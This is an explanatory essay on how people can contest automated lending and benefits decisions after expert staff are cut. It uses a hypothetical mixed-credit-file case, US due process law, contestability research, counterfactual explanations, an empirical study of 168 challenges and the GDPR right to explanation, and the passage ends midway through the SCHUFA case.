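# Contesting automated financial and administrative decisions after the expert staff have been cut

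## How an automated decision is made and how it is challenged

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines from data about them. Banks, insurers and public agencies use software to decide matters that clerks and officials once decided by hand, such as whether to lend to someone, pay a medical claim or keep a family on food assistance. In some cases an employee looks at the result and signs it, and in others nobody looks at it before it takes effect. Organisations buy these systems to save time and money and to treat like cases alike. The software does apply the same rule to every applicant, even when the rule is wrong.

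People who lose out from an automated decision can usually complain, appeal or go to court. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to show that a decision is wrong and have it changed. It depends on those rights and on somebody being able to work out what went wrong. Many organisations have cut the staff who could do that, which may make the right to object less useful.

### Three kinds of system

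The oldest systems run on fixed rules. Programmers rewrite a statute or company policy as conditions, such as "if the household has this many members and earns less than this amount, pay this much." The same facts always produce the same answer, and anyone who can read the code can trace why. Errors are most likely to enter during the rewriting. The law professor Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), points to a federal food stamp rule that gave unemployed adults without children three months of help, subject to six exceptions that lead to further exceptions. A programmer may be tempted to code the three months and leave out the exceptions. In Colorado, programmers put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One of them denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients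 with breast and cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law contained. The system produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations.

Lenders rely heavily on statistical scores. An analyst fits a formula to the records of past borrowers, and the formula turns a new applicant's data into a number, such as the estimated probability *p* that she will default. The lender then picks a threshold. If a repaid loan earns *g* and a default loses *l*, the lender expects to gain only when (1 − *p*)*g* exceeds *pl*, which means *p* must be below *g*/(*g* + *l*). With a gain of $300 and a loss of $2,700, the threshold is 0.10, so an applicant at 0.09 gets the loan and an applicant at 0.11 does not. A score is harder to dispute than a rule because the applicant at 0.11 might well have repaid, yet her score can still be a fair estimate for people with records like hers.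 Her strongest challenge is to the data, since a false entry can raise *p* and she may be able to prove that it is false.

The newest systems are agents, programs that use a language model (software trained on large amounts of text) to read documents, search databases and write down what they find. The Canadian bank TD has one that gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications, according to *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026). At First Internet Bank of Indiana, agents cut the compliance review of small-business loan applications from between eight and ten hours to under one (PYMNTS, *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People*, 2026). This work comes before the decision but affects what the person deciding sees. An agent can also read the whole file and propose an outcome with a written justification. It can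 misread a payslip or miss the letter that settled a dispute. The justification may be fluent whether or not it has made such a mistake, so it is weak evidence of how the agent reached the outcome.

A single application can pass through an agent that assembles the file, a model that scores it, and a fixed rule that rejects anyone with a recent bankruptcy. A person who objects to the result may not know which step to challenge.

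### The staff who corrected errors

Caseworkers in welfare offices and underwriters at lenders used to deal with applicants and know their circumstances. *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a U.S. Supreme Court case about welfare payments in New York City, describes the old arrangement. A caseworker who doubted that someone still qualified had to discuss the doubts with that person first. If the doubts remained, a unit supervisor had to agree, and the recipient could then ask a more senior official to review the record. Much of this is human involvement, meaning a person's part in making the decision before it takes effect, and it stopped many errors because somebody asked a question.

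A specialist in the rules supported the caseworker and knew what the statute required and how the office had come to interpret it. The specialist would notice that no law sets an asset limit for cancer patients. The analyst maintained the model or the code and knew where each field of data came from, which suppliers were careless and what had changed in the last version, and so could tell whether a bad outcome was an isolated error or one of many. The appeals officer had the authority to reverse the decision, and in a difficult case needed the other three to explain it.

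In Colorado, while programmers put off fixing incorrect rules in the automated system, eligibility workers entered fictitious data to make it produce the right result. Officials published 5,943 pages of these workarounds. The staff kept a broken system usable this way, but they also left false facts on file for any appeals officer who later reviewed the case.

Human review does not guarantee a correct decision, however. Eligibility workers in Colorado, California and Texas reviewed and finalised the computer's results, but vast numbers of wrong decisions still went out. Citron blames automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own check would have shown it was wrong. She also expected deskilling, in which workers who come to see themselves as data processors stop learning the rules and eventually cannot check the computer. Review helps when the reviewer knows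 enough to disagree with the computer's result.

Employers differ on how many of these people they expect to need. Crosman reported in *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* (2026) that banks are freezing hiring in some areas as they deploy more AI. First Internet Bank, however, presents its AI agents as a way to make more loans with its current staff.

### Ana's loan

In a hypothetical case, Ana asks an online lender for $12,000 to replace the van she works from. The lender's program requests her file from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of borrowing and repayment and sells them to lenders. The file wrongly includes a default on a credit card that belonged to another woman with almost the same name. Because of this error, the lender's model puts Ana's probability of default at 0.17 instead of 0.04. The program refuses applicants above 0.10, and it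 refuses Ana in under a minute.

Ana is invented, but mixed credit files are real. In testimony to Congress for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, Wu (2021) listed files that combine two people's credit histories among the abuses that continued to harm borrowers. *Consumer Reporting Agencies*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how a bureau can match data to the wrong person when two people share a common name. Bureaus deliberately accept imperfect matches because applicants mistype details and lenders omit them. According to *Twins double the fun*, a page on mixed files by the law firm Berger Montague, a bureau may attach an account to someone even when some digits of the Social Security number don't match, as long as several other details do. The firm is looking for clients, so it is not a neutral source, but the mechanism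 it describes fits what the GAO found.

In an advisory opinion, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2021) stated that matching on names alone falls short of the "reasonable procedures" for accuracy that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires. The agency withdrew most of its guidance in 2025, so the opinion is best read as history, but the Act still requires those procedures.

An analyst at Ana's lender had noticed that files from this bureau sometimes listed accounts at addresses where the applicant had never lived, and she used to pull those applications for an underwriter to check. She had never written this step into the code or the manual, so it stopped when the lender cut her team.

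### The steps of a challenge, and where Ana's can stall

A challenge begins with notice, because people cannot contest a decision they don't know about. Ana gets an email, but some people in Citron's account got no notice. California's and Texas's benefits systems cut people off without warning. A federal program that matches names to find parents who owe child support labelled some people as debtors, and they never heard of their supposed debts. In 2005, Florida's online benefits form had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, and there was no other way to apply, so those relatives never received a refusal they could appeal.

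An explanation is a statement to the affected person of why a decision came out as it did, and Ana's email contains a short one: "serious delinquency on credit file". Her file does show a serious delinquency, but the explanation doesn't help her find out whose it is. If Ana takes it to mean the phone bill she once paid late, her challenge ends here, and the lender's statistics will count her as a customer who accepted the decision. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which came out of a January 2024 workshop of officials, technologists and lawyers, lists opaque letters among the things that keep people from contesting automated decisions, along with trade secrecy and the difference in resources between a citizen and a government.

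If Ana suspects something is wrong, she needs access to the bureau's file, which would show her the strange credit card. To show that the card determined the outcome, she would also need the lender's decision record, meaning the stored inputs, rules, model version and steps from which someone can reconstruct the decision. Some systems don't keep this record. Citron found that the benefits systems in Colorado and Texas did not record the facts or rules behind each small step the computer took, so later reviewers could not retrace the decisions.

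Ana then asks the lender for an internal review. This is human review, in which a person re-examines a decision after the affected person objects. The reviewer, the person or body that decides the challenge, is in this case an appeals officer. He opens the file, sees the default, reruns the model and gets 0.17 again. This confirms the arithmetic, which was never the problem. The analyst would have looked at the address, but the officer sees a customer denying a debt, as customers do every day. One recommendation from the Lawfare workshop is that claimants should have the right to present relevant facts that the automated process left out. Ana's address history is such a fact, but the officer has to understand why it matters.

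He tells her to take it up with the bureau, which is sensible advice but may not be enough. In a similar case, the child-support program had picked the wrong man for a $206,000 debt, and he and his lawyer needed more than two months to persuade a California district attorney's office of the mistake. Complaints to the credit bureaus can also fail. According to CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023), the three largest bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, reported relief, usually a change to the person's credit report, in nearly 25% of complaints in 2019 but less than 2% in 2021. Two of the three reported fewer staff on complaints and disputes over 2020 and 2021, and Equifax attributed its reduction to automation. Staffing alone may not explain the drop. The CFPB found that the bureaus had refused to review most complaints because they suspected, without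 proof, that third parties were behind them, and in 2022 TransUnion reported relief in most complaints and Experian in nearly half. Even people who got a correction sometimes found that the bureau had changed the wrong entry, or that one bureau had fixed an error that another left in place.

External review is carried out by a body independent of the one that made the decision, such as an ombudsman, a tribunal or a court. *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in The UK Administrative Justice* (Alshehri, 2026), a doctoral thesis on British tribunals, ombudsmen and courts, identifies a shortage of expertise inside the review bodies as one of the main obstacles, together with a lack of transparency and a gap in regulation. An outside reviewer who takes up Ana's case will eventually ask the lender why it trusted that file, and the lender has nobody left who can answer properly.

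Even if she wins, she needs a fresh decision on a corrected file, and by then the van may be sold and the interest rate higher. A reviewer who can only declare the refusal mistaken would leave her in about the same position as before. In benefit cases the usual remedy is back payment, which replaces the missing money but does not compensate the claimant for having gone months without it.

The last step is correcting the system, which Ana has the least reason to pursue. The bureau deletes one entry from her file, but its matching program still accepts near-identical names, the lender still doesn't check addresses, and the next applicant with a common name has to start again from the refusal email. Publicity may not speed up this step. Newspapers wrote about Colorado's treatment of cancer patients in 2005, but the state did not correct the rule until March 2007.

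### Where the right to a hearing comes from

Lawyers worked out most of these steps before software made the decisions. The Due Process Clauses of the US Constitution bar government from taking a person's property without fair procedure, and in *Goldberg v. Kelly* the Supreme Court treated welfare payments as something close to property. New York City let recipients send a written statement to a senior official before it cut them off. They could get a full hearing before an independent officer only afterwards, with back payment if they won. The Court found this inadequate because a person with no other income could lose "the very means by which to live" while waiting.

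The hearing had to come before payments stopped. The recipient had to receive timely notice with detailed reasons, and she could state her case orally, confront adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer if she could get one. The decision had to rest on the rules and the evidence from the hearing, with reasons given. The decision-maker had to be impartial and could not have taken part in the original determination. The Court also refused to let the caseworker present the recipient's side, since the caseworker usually gathered the facts against her. Justice Black dissented, objecting that government would now have to go on paying people to whom it owed nothing, many of whom could never pay it back.

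Six years later the Court pulled back, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after a state agency considered a questionnaire and medical reports, wrote to him with its tentative reasons and received his written reply. He sued for a hearing of the Goldberg type before the payments stopped. The Court weighed three things:

1. the private interest that the decision affects;
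2. the risk of error under the existing procedure, and the probable value of added safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

In Mathews v. Eldridge, the Supreme Court weighed the claimant's interest, the risk of error and the government's interest, and Eldridge lost on all three. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so the Court thought the typical hardship was smaller than in a welfare case. It also reasoned that oral argument adds little to doctors' written reports, and that a claimant's representative could see everything in the file. More hearings would cost money, which might "come out of the pockets of the deserving". The Court conceded that a claimant could wait more than a year for a final decision. Justice Brennan, dissenting, noted that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture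 to repossession, and that the family was sleeping in one bed.

Neither case helps Ana directly, because due process binds the government and her lender is a private company. Any rights she has come from statute. But the Mathews test still governs what procedure an American agency owes the people it makes decisions about, and in 2008 Citron asked how the test applies when a program makes the decision.

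Courts disqualify a hearing officer who has a personal stake in the case or a connection to the parties, but not one who generally trusts computers. An officer can therefore be legally impartial and still accept the computer's finding every time. She proposed training hearing officers about automation bias, requiring them to explain in detail any reliance on a computer's finding, and requiring agencies to keep audit trails (called decision records here) and test the code before using it.

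The other, more original part is about money. A claimant may need an expert to read the code and show that a program is wrong. If the expert costs $30,000 and the claimant stands to lose $4,000 in benefits, a court applying Mathews to that case alone will refuse. This was fair enough in the test's early cases, because granting one person a hearing meant paying for a hearing for everyone who came after. With software, the expert's fee is paid only once, and after a programmer fixes the rule, every later case benefits at almost no extra cost. If the same faulty rule would cost a thousand other people $4,000 each, the fee could prevent up to $4 million in losses. Even if the expert had only a one-in-twenty chance of finding the fault, the expected benefit would be $200,000. Citron would have courts count the benefits across all the cases, with future benefits discounted to their present value.

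The argument's arithmetic is sound, but it depends on the agency in two ways. First, someone has to change the code after the hearing, and Colorado's programmers, under heavy pressure, took years to make some fixes. Second, the court has to know roughly how many people the fault affects. An analyst inside the agency could look that up in an afternoon. Once the analyst is gone, the claimant's expert has to prove it from outside, on a budget the court has not yet approved.

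## Why an explanation is not enough to contest a decision

The expert in Citron's example has to find out whether a decision was right, and an explanation does not establish that. Ana's email gave the true reason for her refusal, but the refusal was still wrong.

The decision is contestable only if Ana can show this and also get the decision changed. She could prove that the card isn't hers to an officer who has no power to reopen the application, or she could have no evidence to give an officer who does have that power. An explanation sometimes helps with the proof, but it gives nobody the power to change the decision.

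### Explanation, recourse, oversight and audit

An organisation can offer several things that resemble a chance to contest a decision.

| Term | What it provides | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Why the decision came out as it did | "Serious delinquency on credit file" |
| Recourse | What the person could change to get a yes next time | Ask for a smaller loan |
| Oversight | Someone who watches the system on the organisation's behalf | A manager who samples refusals each month |
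| Audit | An examination of how the system treats many people | A study of how often the model misjudges self-employed applicants |
| Contestability | A way to show that this decision is wrong and have it changed | Proof that the card isn't hers, and a new decision |

Recourse is the easiest to confuse with contesting a decision, because both aim at approval. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) points out that recourse looks forward to the next application and accepts the last decision as sound. A person who contests a decision thinks it was mistaken, and the organisation may prefer that she never finds the mistake. If Ana seeks recourse by asking for $6,000, she may get half the price of a van, but the other woman's default stays on Ana's file.

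Ana takes no part in oversight or audits. The manager might not choose her refusal for review. An audit might find that the model is right 95% of the time, which doesn't help someone in the other 5%. If the audit did find a fault, she could cite it, but she would still have to show that it affected her.

### Three accounts of what it takes to contest

Lawyers usually define contestability by the procedure a person gets. The workshop behind Lawfare's report, for example, treated it as a right to know why the government is making a decision and an opportunity to challenge it. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that the law should add an individual right to contest that also covers decisions by private companies. They start from the principle, long defended in due process theory, that people should be able to challenge decisions that significantly affect them. Software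 now makes many such decisions, for companies as well as governments, but American proposals for regulating it have relied mostly on audits and impact assessments, in which the affected person has no part.

Kaminski and Urban sort versions of this right along two axes. The first runs from rules, which fix details such as notice and deadlines in advance, to standards, which leave them to whoever applies the law later. The second runs from rights that guarantee only a procedure to rights that also define when the person is entitled to win. One of their examples, the American law on disputed credit card charges, is an encouraging precedent because private companies handle these disputes in large numbers. But it is an easy case, because a cardholder knows whether she bought the television. Ana doesn't know what is in her file and can't judge whether 0.17 is the right number. The same procedure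 would give her a deadline and a reply, but not the grounds for a complaint.

Huang and Grote define contestability as providing that missing material, the information a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. "Revoked" here covers a review, a correction or a rerun as well as a reversal. They distinguish a triggering standard, under which the information is enough to start a review, from an overturn standard, under which it is enough to reverse the decision, and they adopt the first. This is sensible for people who begin with almost no information, but under it Ana can contest the decision as soon as she can force a review, and her review consisted of an officer rerunning the model on the same false data. Their definition also assumes that no person took part in the decision, which they admit is often unrealistic.

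*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) starts from the decision-maker's own aims. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay. Let *y* be 1 if Ana would repay and 0 if she would not. The "normatively correct" decision is to lend when *y* is 1, but nobody can observe *y* in advance, so the lender has to use a probability instead. Let *x* be the true facts about Ana on the points the lender considers, and *p*(*x*) the true probability that someone with those facts repays. The "epistemically correct" decision is to lend when *p*(*x*) exceeds a threshold τ.

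The lender's program instead applies an estimated model, *p̂*, to the recorded facts, *x̃*, and lends when *p̂*(*x̃*) exceeds τ. Ana's lender accepts a default risk of up to 0.10, so τ is 0.90. The model puts her probability of repaying at 0.83 on the recorded facts and would put it at 0.96 on the true facts. Her problem is that *x̃* differs from *x*. Another applicant's problem might be that *p̂* is a bad estimate of *p*, or that *x* leaves out something important about him. A decision is epistemically contestable when it differs from the epistemically correct one, and normatively contestable when it differs from *y*.

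Freiesleben and colleagues then reason that decision-makers have committed themselves to these principles, so a person who proves a departure from them has a claim to reversal without first having to win an argument about fairness. This argument is attractive because most disputes are negotiated and never reach a court. But it assumes that the lender cares about each decision, when it may care only about its total profit. Ana's threshold is based on the lender earning $300 on a repaid loan and losing $2,700 on a default, so the expected profit from lending to her is 0.96 × $300 − 0.04 × $2,700, or $180. If it costs more than $180 to have a competent person look into her complaint, the lender saves money by leaving the error uncorrected. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial and leave that problem for later work.

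### What a counterfactual explanation would tell Ana

An improved email from the lender might read, "With no default on your file, you would have been approved." This is a counterfactual explanation, which *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed as a way to help people understand decisions, contest them and change future ones. A program produces it by searching through altered versions of the application for the one that differs least from the original and gets the opposite result. For Ana, this is the nearest *x*′ whose default risk is no higher than 0.10. The search only requires running the model many times, so nobody needs to understand how the model works internally.

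The new email helps Ana more than the old one did. She knows she has never defaulted on anything, and she now knows that this one entry decided the outcome, so she has a reason to order her file from the credit bureau and look for the entry.

The lender could have given the applicant a less useful explanation that was also true. Suppose that a request for $6,000 would also have passed, with a risk of 0.09. The lender could then have written, "Had you asked for $6,000, you would have been approved," and she would have learned nothing about the default. Which explanation she gets depends on how the lender measures the difference between two applications, and there is no obviously right way to weigh a change in the loan amount against a default. Huang and Grote call this the Rashomon problem, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. An organisation that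 wants to avoid a dispute can choose the true explanation that is least useful to the person.

For a false input, they recommend the simpler step of showing the applicant her record and asking whether it is right. Their example is a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has her debt-to-income ratio wrong. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention a ratio she already met. If she could see the recorded ratio, she could correct it at once.

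Even an accurate and well-chosen counterfactual cannot show that the decision rule is bad, because the search for it takes the rule as given. A counterfactual explanation would have told one of the cancer patients in Colorado, "With fewer assets, you would have been approved." The software did work that way, but a patient who believed the explanation might have spent her savings to meet a limit that was not in any law.

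An explanation can also fail to reveal a biased model. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience and would also have got it if he were white. A search for the smallest change that would reverse the decision may return only the extra year. Kenji needs to know about the effect of race, and he should be able to rely on it even though it isn't the smallest change. Checking for every such bias soon becomes laborious because a model may treat Black women badly without treating Black men or white women badly. With three protected characteristics there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023. Many lenders' models also have no field for race to change, so an applicant would have to guess which other field, such as postcode, stands in for it.

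A decision is even harder to contest when the model lacks a relevant fact, because a counterfactual can mention only the model's inputs. Huang and Grote describe a vegan patient, Yaojun, whom a hospital's model marks as at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable in general, because vegan diets tend to be low in iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. To see that the prediction is probably wrong for him, he has to know why the model associates diet with fatigue and why that association does not hold for someone with his illness. A doctor would see this quickly. In Ana's case, the missing fact is that she has never lived at the card's billing address, and the analyst who used to check for that is gone.

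Freiesleben and colleagues prove a more general limit on what explanations can show. People judge explanations against rules of thumb, for instance that two nearly identical applicants should get the same answer. Suppose Ana learns that someone exactly like her, but with $50 more in monthly income, would have got the loan. If the rule of thumb applies to this pair, the lender has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may be approving the other applicant. Ana has shown only that there is an error in her case or one close to it, and nearly every model makes some errors. Freiesleben and colleagues reach similar results for two other popular techniques. LIME fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around one case, and Anchors looks for a set of facts that almost always determines the result.

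The rule of thumb is unreliable near a cutoff, as they recognise. Every threshold separates some people who are almost identical, and a lender that refuses a 17-year-old and accepts an 18-year-old has made no mistake.

### Evidence that should change the decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. Ana's case fits one of them, an incorrect input. If she proves that her true record has no default, and the model approves that record, the lender can refuse her only by doubting its own model. To show this, she needs to see the data the model used, and someone has to run the model on the corrected version.

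Equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. Anyone who builds a model makes some arbitrary choices, down to the random numbers that start the training, and different choices would have changed the decisions for some people while leaving the model just as accurate overall. Suppose a lender trains 100 equally accurate models, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve him. The lender's method then gets this applicant wrong at least 30% of the time, because 30 models are wrong if he should be refused and 70 are wrong if he should be approved.

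That theorem describes the method, so the refusal the applicant received may still be correct. The evidence is therefore better suited to meeting Huang and Grote's triggering standard than to getting the refusal reversed. The theorem also assumes that the inputs are right. In Ana's case, all 100 models would use the same false default as an input, and might well all produce a refusal.

The last kind is overruling evidence, a relevant fact that the model never considered. If a program flags a student for cheating, she can bring her drafts and notes. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more evidence does not make decisions wrong more often on average, provided that the decision-maker uses it perfectly. In practice the lender has no model for drafts, notes or old addresses, so a person must weigh them and allow for applicants sending only what helps them, as underwriters used to do.

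### What happened in 168 cases

Legal cases give some indication of how much evidence matters in practice. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, divides failed challenges into five types, according to what the person lacks:

1. Opacity: she doesn't know why the decision was made.
2. Explanation without evidence: she has reasons but cannot check them.
3. Evidence without a forum: she can show the error, but nobody will hear her.
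4. A forum without standards: a reviewer hears her, but no criteria determine who wins.
5. Standards without remedies: she wins and nothing changes.

Most rules on automated decisions deal with opacity. Stewart argues that they neglect people who have an explanation but no evidence, which is Ana's position after her email. To test how much evidence matters, he collected 168 cases from 2012 to 2025 in which someone challenged a decision that an algorithm helped to make. The cases cover employment, housing, healthcare, policing, benefits, credit and online platforms. He counted a case as a success if it ended in a judgment for the challenger, a court order, a regulator's finding against the organisation or a settlement of at least $50,000.

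| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among resolved cases, 101 of 109 challengers with some access to evidence succeeded, compared with 1 of 11 without it. The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Among challengers with access, 94% succeeded whether they had a detailed explanation or none. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence lost.

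Ana cannot use these figures to estimate her chances. Lawyers turn away people who have no evidence, so most hopeless cases never reach a court. Judges may also be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong, in which case the strength of the claim explains both the access and the win. Stewart says the association almost certainly reflects such selection. In borderline cases, he also recorded partial access if the challenger could make a specific, testable claim about the system and no access if the claim stayed general, so his measure of access partly reflects how good the case was.

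Stewart coded every case alone. He recoded 50 of them two weeks later and reached the same answer on access in 47, but this shows only that he was consistent. The group without access is also very small, and the paper's counts for it are inconsistent. The text says the challengers had access in three losing cases, against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, but the case list says they had none. By the case list's figures, 1 of 14 challengers without access succeeded. The contrast with challengers who had access remains, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

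Many of the successes also differ from a personal appeal. The credit and consumer group includes the US Federal Trade Commission's actions against DoNotPay, for false claims about its "robot lawyer", and against Grubhub, for hidden fees. Regulators can demand documents that Ana cannot. In Stewart's breakdown, government agencies obtained evidence in all 34 of their resolved cases, while people with a private lawyer or no lawyer did not obtain any in 9 of 32.

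Access doesn't guarantee a win either. All six platform cases failed, although Stewart codes them as having full access. He attributes the losses to Section 230, the American law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. "Full access" seems generous, because the courts decided these suits on the pleadings, before the parties exchanged evidence. The cases do show that a challenger can describe an algorithm's harm in detail and still lose because the law gives her no claim.

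In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), the computer scientists Cen, Ismael and Zheng reach a similar conclusion by examining the arguments in individual cases. They describe how a court will not order a company to disclose its system until the challenger shows why she needs it, which she often cannot do without seeing the system. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a visa applicant wanted to examine Chinook, software that arranges applicants' details for immigration officers. The government described it as a display tool and said that officers made the decisions. The court found the officers' working notes and a risk indicator irrelevant and did not order their disclosure. The department had already deleted the spreadsheets that the officers had used, as it did daily.

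In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld a sentence from a judge who had seen a secret formula's estimate of the defendant's risk of reoffending. The court thought it enough that Loomis could see his score, check the answers and criminal record that went into it, and point to earlier studies of the formula's accuracy. Cen and colleagues object that he could not tell from this whether the score reflected anything about him or only the group the formula placed him in. Unlike Ana, he could at least check the inputs.

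Stewart found one success without access, in 2021, when California's unemployment agency reversed mass lockouts of claimants after a public outcry and pressure from legislators. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 public disputes over AI systems and found that such pressure can work where individual complaints fail, although the gains are often partial or reversible. They advise campaigners to keep up the pressure until the organisation has done what it promised. Public pressure needs many people with a visible grievance in common, but a mixed credit file usually harms one person at a time, and that person may not know it has happened to anyone else.

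### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes "counterfactual interrogation", which would let anyone who receives an adverse decision made with material help from an algorithm test that algorithm. The affected person would choose which changes to test, whereas in a counterfactual explanation the organisation chooses which change to report. She would have 30 days to ask for access and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her application. For each one she would see the score, its margin of uncertainty and where it ranks among other people's, but not the code or the training data. The organisation would have to run the tests on the version of the model that made the decision, and if it had not kept that version, the presumption would favour her.

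In his example, an employer's screening program gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. That doesn't prove age discrimination, but it gives her grounds for an appeal in which the employer must justify the difference. Any change that moves a score across the threshold would be grounds for an appeal. So would a shift of more than 15 percentile points, a shift of more than 5 percentile points for someone close to the threshold, or at least three changes that fit a known pattern of discrimination.

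Freiesleben and colleagues want people to have limited "what-if" access, and Huang and Grote recommend letting people query the model repeatedly with questions they choose themselves. But Huang and Grote doubt that most people would know what to ask. A patient with a headache knows his own habits but still needs a doctor to ask the right questions. Huang and Grote therefore want case workers who know the model, the field and earlier disputes to help people choose their queries. This is largely the knowledge that organisations lose when they cut experienced staff.

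Ana could use such a test to show the officer that the default entry decided the outcome, because deleting it would lower her risk from 0.17 to 0.04. But the risk would fall by the same amount for someone who had really defaulted, so Ana would still need the bureau's records to prove that the entry was false. She also could not test the billing address, because the lender's model has no field for it.

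Critics will probably worry first that applicants could game the tests. Stewart argues that 50 queries are too few to reconstruct a typical system, since they cover less than 1% of the possible combinations. But a dishonest applicant can find an income cutoff without reconstructing the system. By halving the range each time, she can locate the cutoff to the nearest $100 within a $100,000 range in about ten queries, so 50 would be enough to find five such cutoffs. This does little harm if the lender verifies income, but considerable harm if it takes the applicant's word. Groups could also pool their queries, a risk that Stewart rates as medium to high. He would track repeated patterns and, for fraud detection, let only licensed representatives run the tests. He cites fair housing testing in the United States as a precedent. Since 1968, testers there have sent landlords paired applications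 that differ only in a trait such as race, without the widespread gaming that sceptics expected. The comparison is imperfect because those testers learn only the landlord's answer, not a score. Organisations could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the live one, so Stewart would have regulators run unannounced checks.

Companies will also object that their systems are trade secrets. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which defendants sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. A right to test avoids much of this conflict, since the company hands over no code. Cen and colleagues suggest that documents, test results or supervised access can often serve the same purpose as the code. But some faults are visible only in the code. Reviewers of FST, a similar DNA program, found that it discarded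 certain weakly informative data, which could overstate the likelihood of guilt. The published method did not mention this, and a defendant who tested the program by altering the inputs might never have noticed.

Stewart's argument about cost is his least convincing. He points out that Americans file about eight million credit report disputes a year, which cost $5 to $10 each to handle, and infers that testing would add only a single-digit percentage to the cost of running a system. But disputes may be cheap to handle because nobody looks at them closely, and poor handling of complaints keeps errors like Ana's on file.

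The number of appeals could also be much larger than Stewart expects. He estimates that about 8% of altered inputs would move a score by 20 percentile points. If a standard set contained 15 tests, and each had an independent 8% chance of producing such a shift, about 71% of refused applicants would find at least one. The true figure would be lower if the tests tended to succeed or fail together, but higher at his proposed threshold of 15 points, which is easier to cross. Somebody would have to decide in each case whether the difference was legitimate. In Stewart's version of Maria's appeal, an employer loses if it can answer only that the model learned from past data and that it doesn't know why the score changed. That would make it expensive to dismiss the people who could have found out, as long as the adjudicator knows enough to recognise a bad answer.

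## The legal right to reasons

Existing law mostly grants people a right to reasons, while Stewart's right to test a system is only a proposal. In the European Union, the right to reasons covers almost any organisation that decides about people by computer. In the United States, it comes from separate statutes for credit and a few other dealings. In both places the organisation that made the decision writes the reasons, so their quality depends on what its remaining staff know.

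### The dispute over the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018, deals with automated decisions in four articles. Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to inform people when it obtains their data, from them or from somebody else. Article 15 lets people request their data and an account of how the organisation uses it, normally free of charge and within a month. If the organisation makes decisions that Article 22 covers, these three articles also require it to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

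Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human review, give their side and contest the decision.

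None of these articles mentions an explanation of an individual decision. The phrase appears only in Recital 71, an introductory paragraph that courts use to interpret the regulation but that is not binding. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) concluded that people had no right to such an explanation. The paper distinguished explaining how a system works in general, which an organisation can do before it decides anything, from explaining a particular decision, which it can do only afterwards. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation obtains the data, so "the logic involved" there can only mean how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, and the paper argued that they should mean the same thing even when a person invokes the article after a refusal. The drafting history supported this reading,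 because legislators had considered putting a right to an explanation in the binding text but left it in the recital.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that this reading neglects the word "meaningful". The information has to mean something to the person who receives it and be good enough to help her object if she wants to. They also doubted that explaining the system could be separated from explaining the decision. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a person who has her inputs and a full account of the model can work out why it refused her.

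If Ana had applied to a lender in Vienna, the first reading would entitle her to a paragraph about how the lender scores applicants. A lawyer can write that once, when the system goes live, and no one has to review it again. The second reading would entitle her to information about her own refusal, which the lender has to produce separately for each person who asks.

### Who has to explain a score

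Before the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, could say what an explanation must contain, it had to decide who owes one when a lender relies on another company's score. In that case, a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, to share her data and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it made no decisions and only supplied a score, which its customers were free to ignore.

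If SCHUFA had won, the lender would have had to explain a score without knowing how it was calculated, while SCHUFA, which did know, would have owed no explanation. The Court closed this gap in December 2023 by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision where, as the Irish law firm Arthur Cox puts it, a third party "draws strongly" on the score to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

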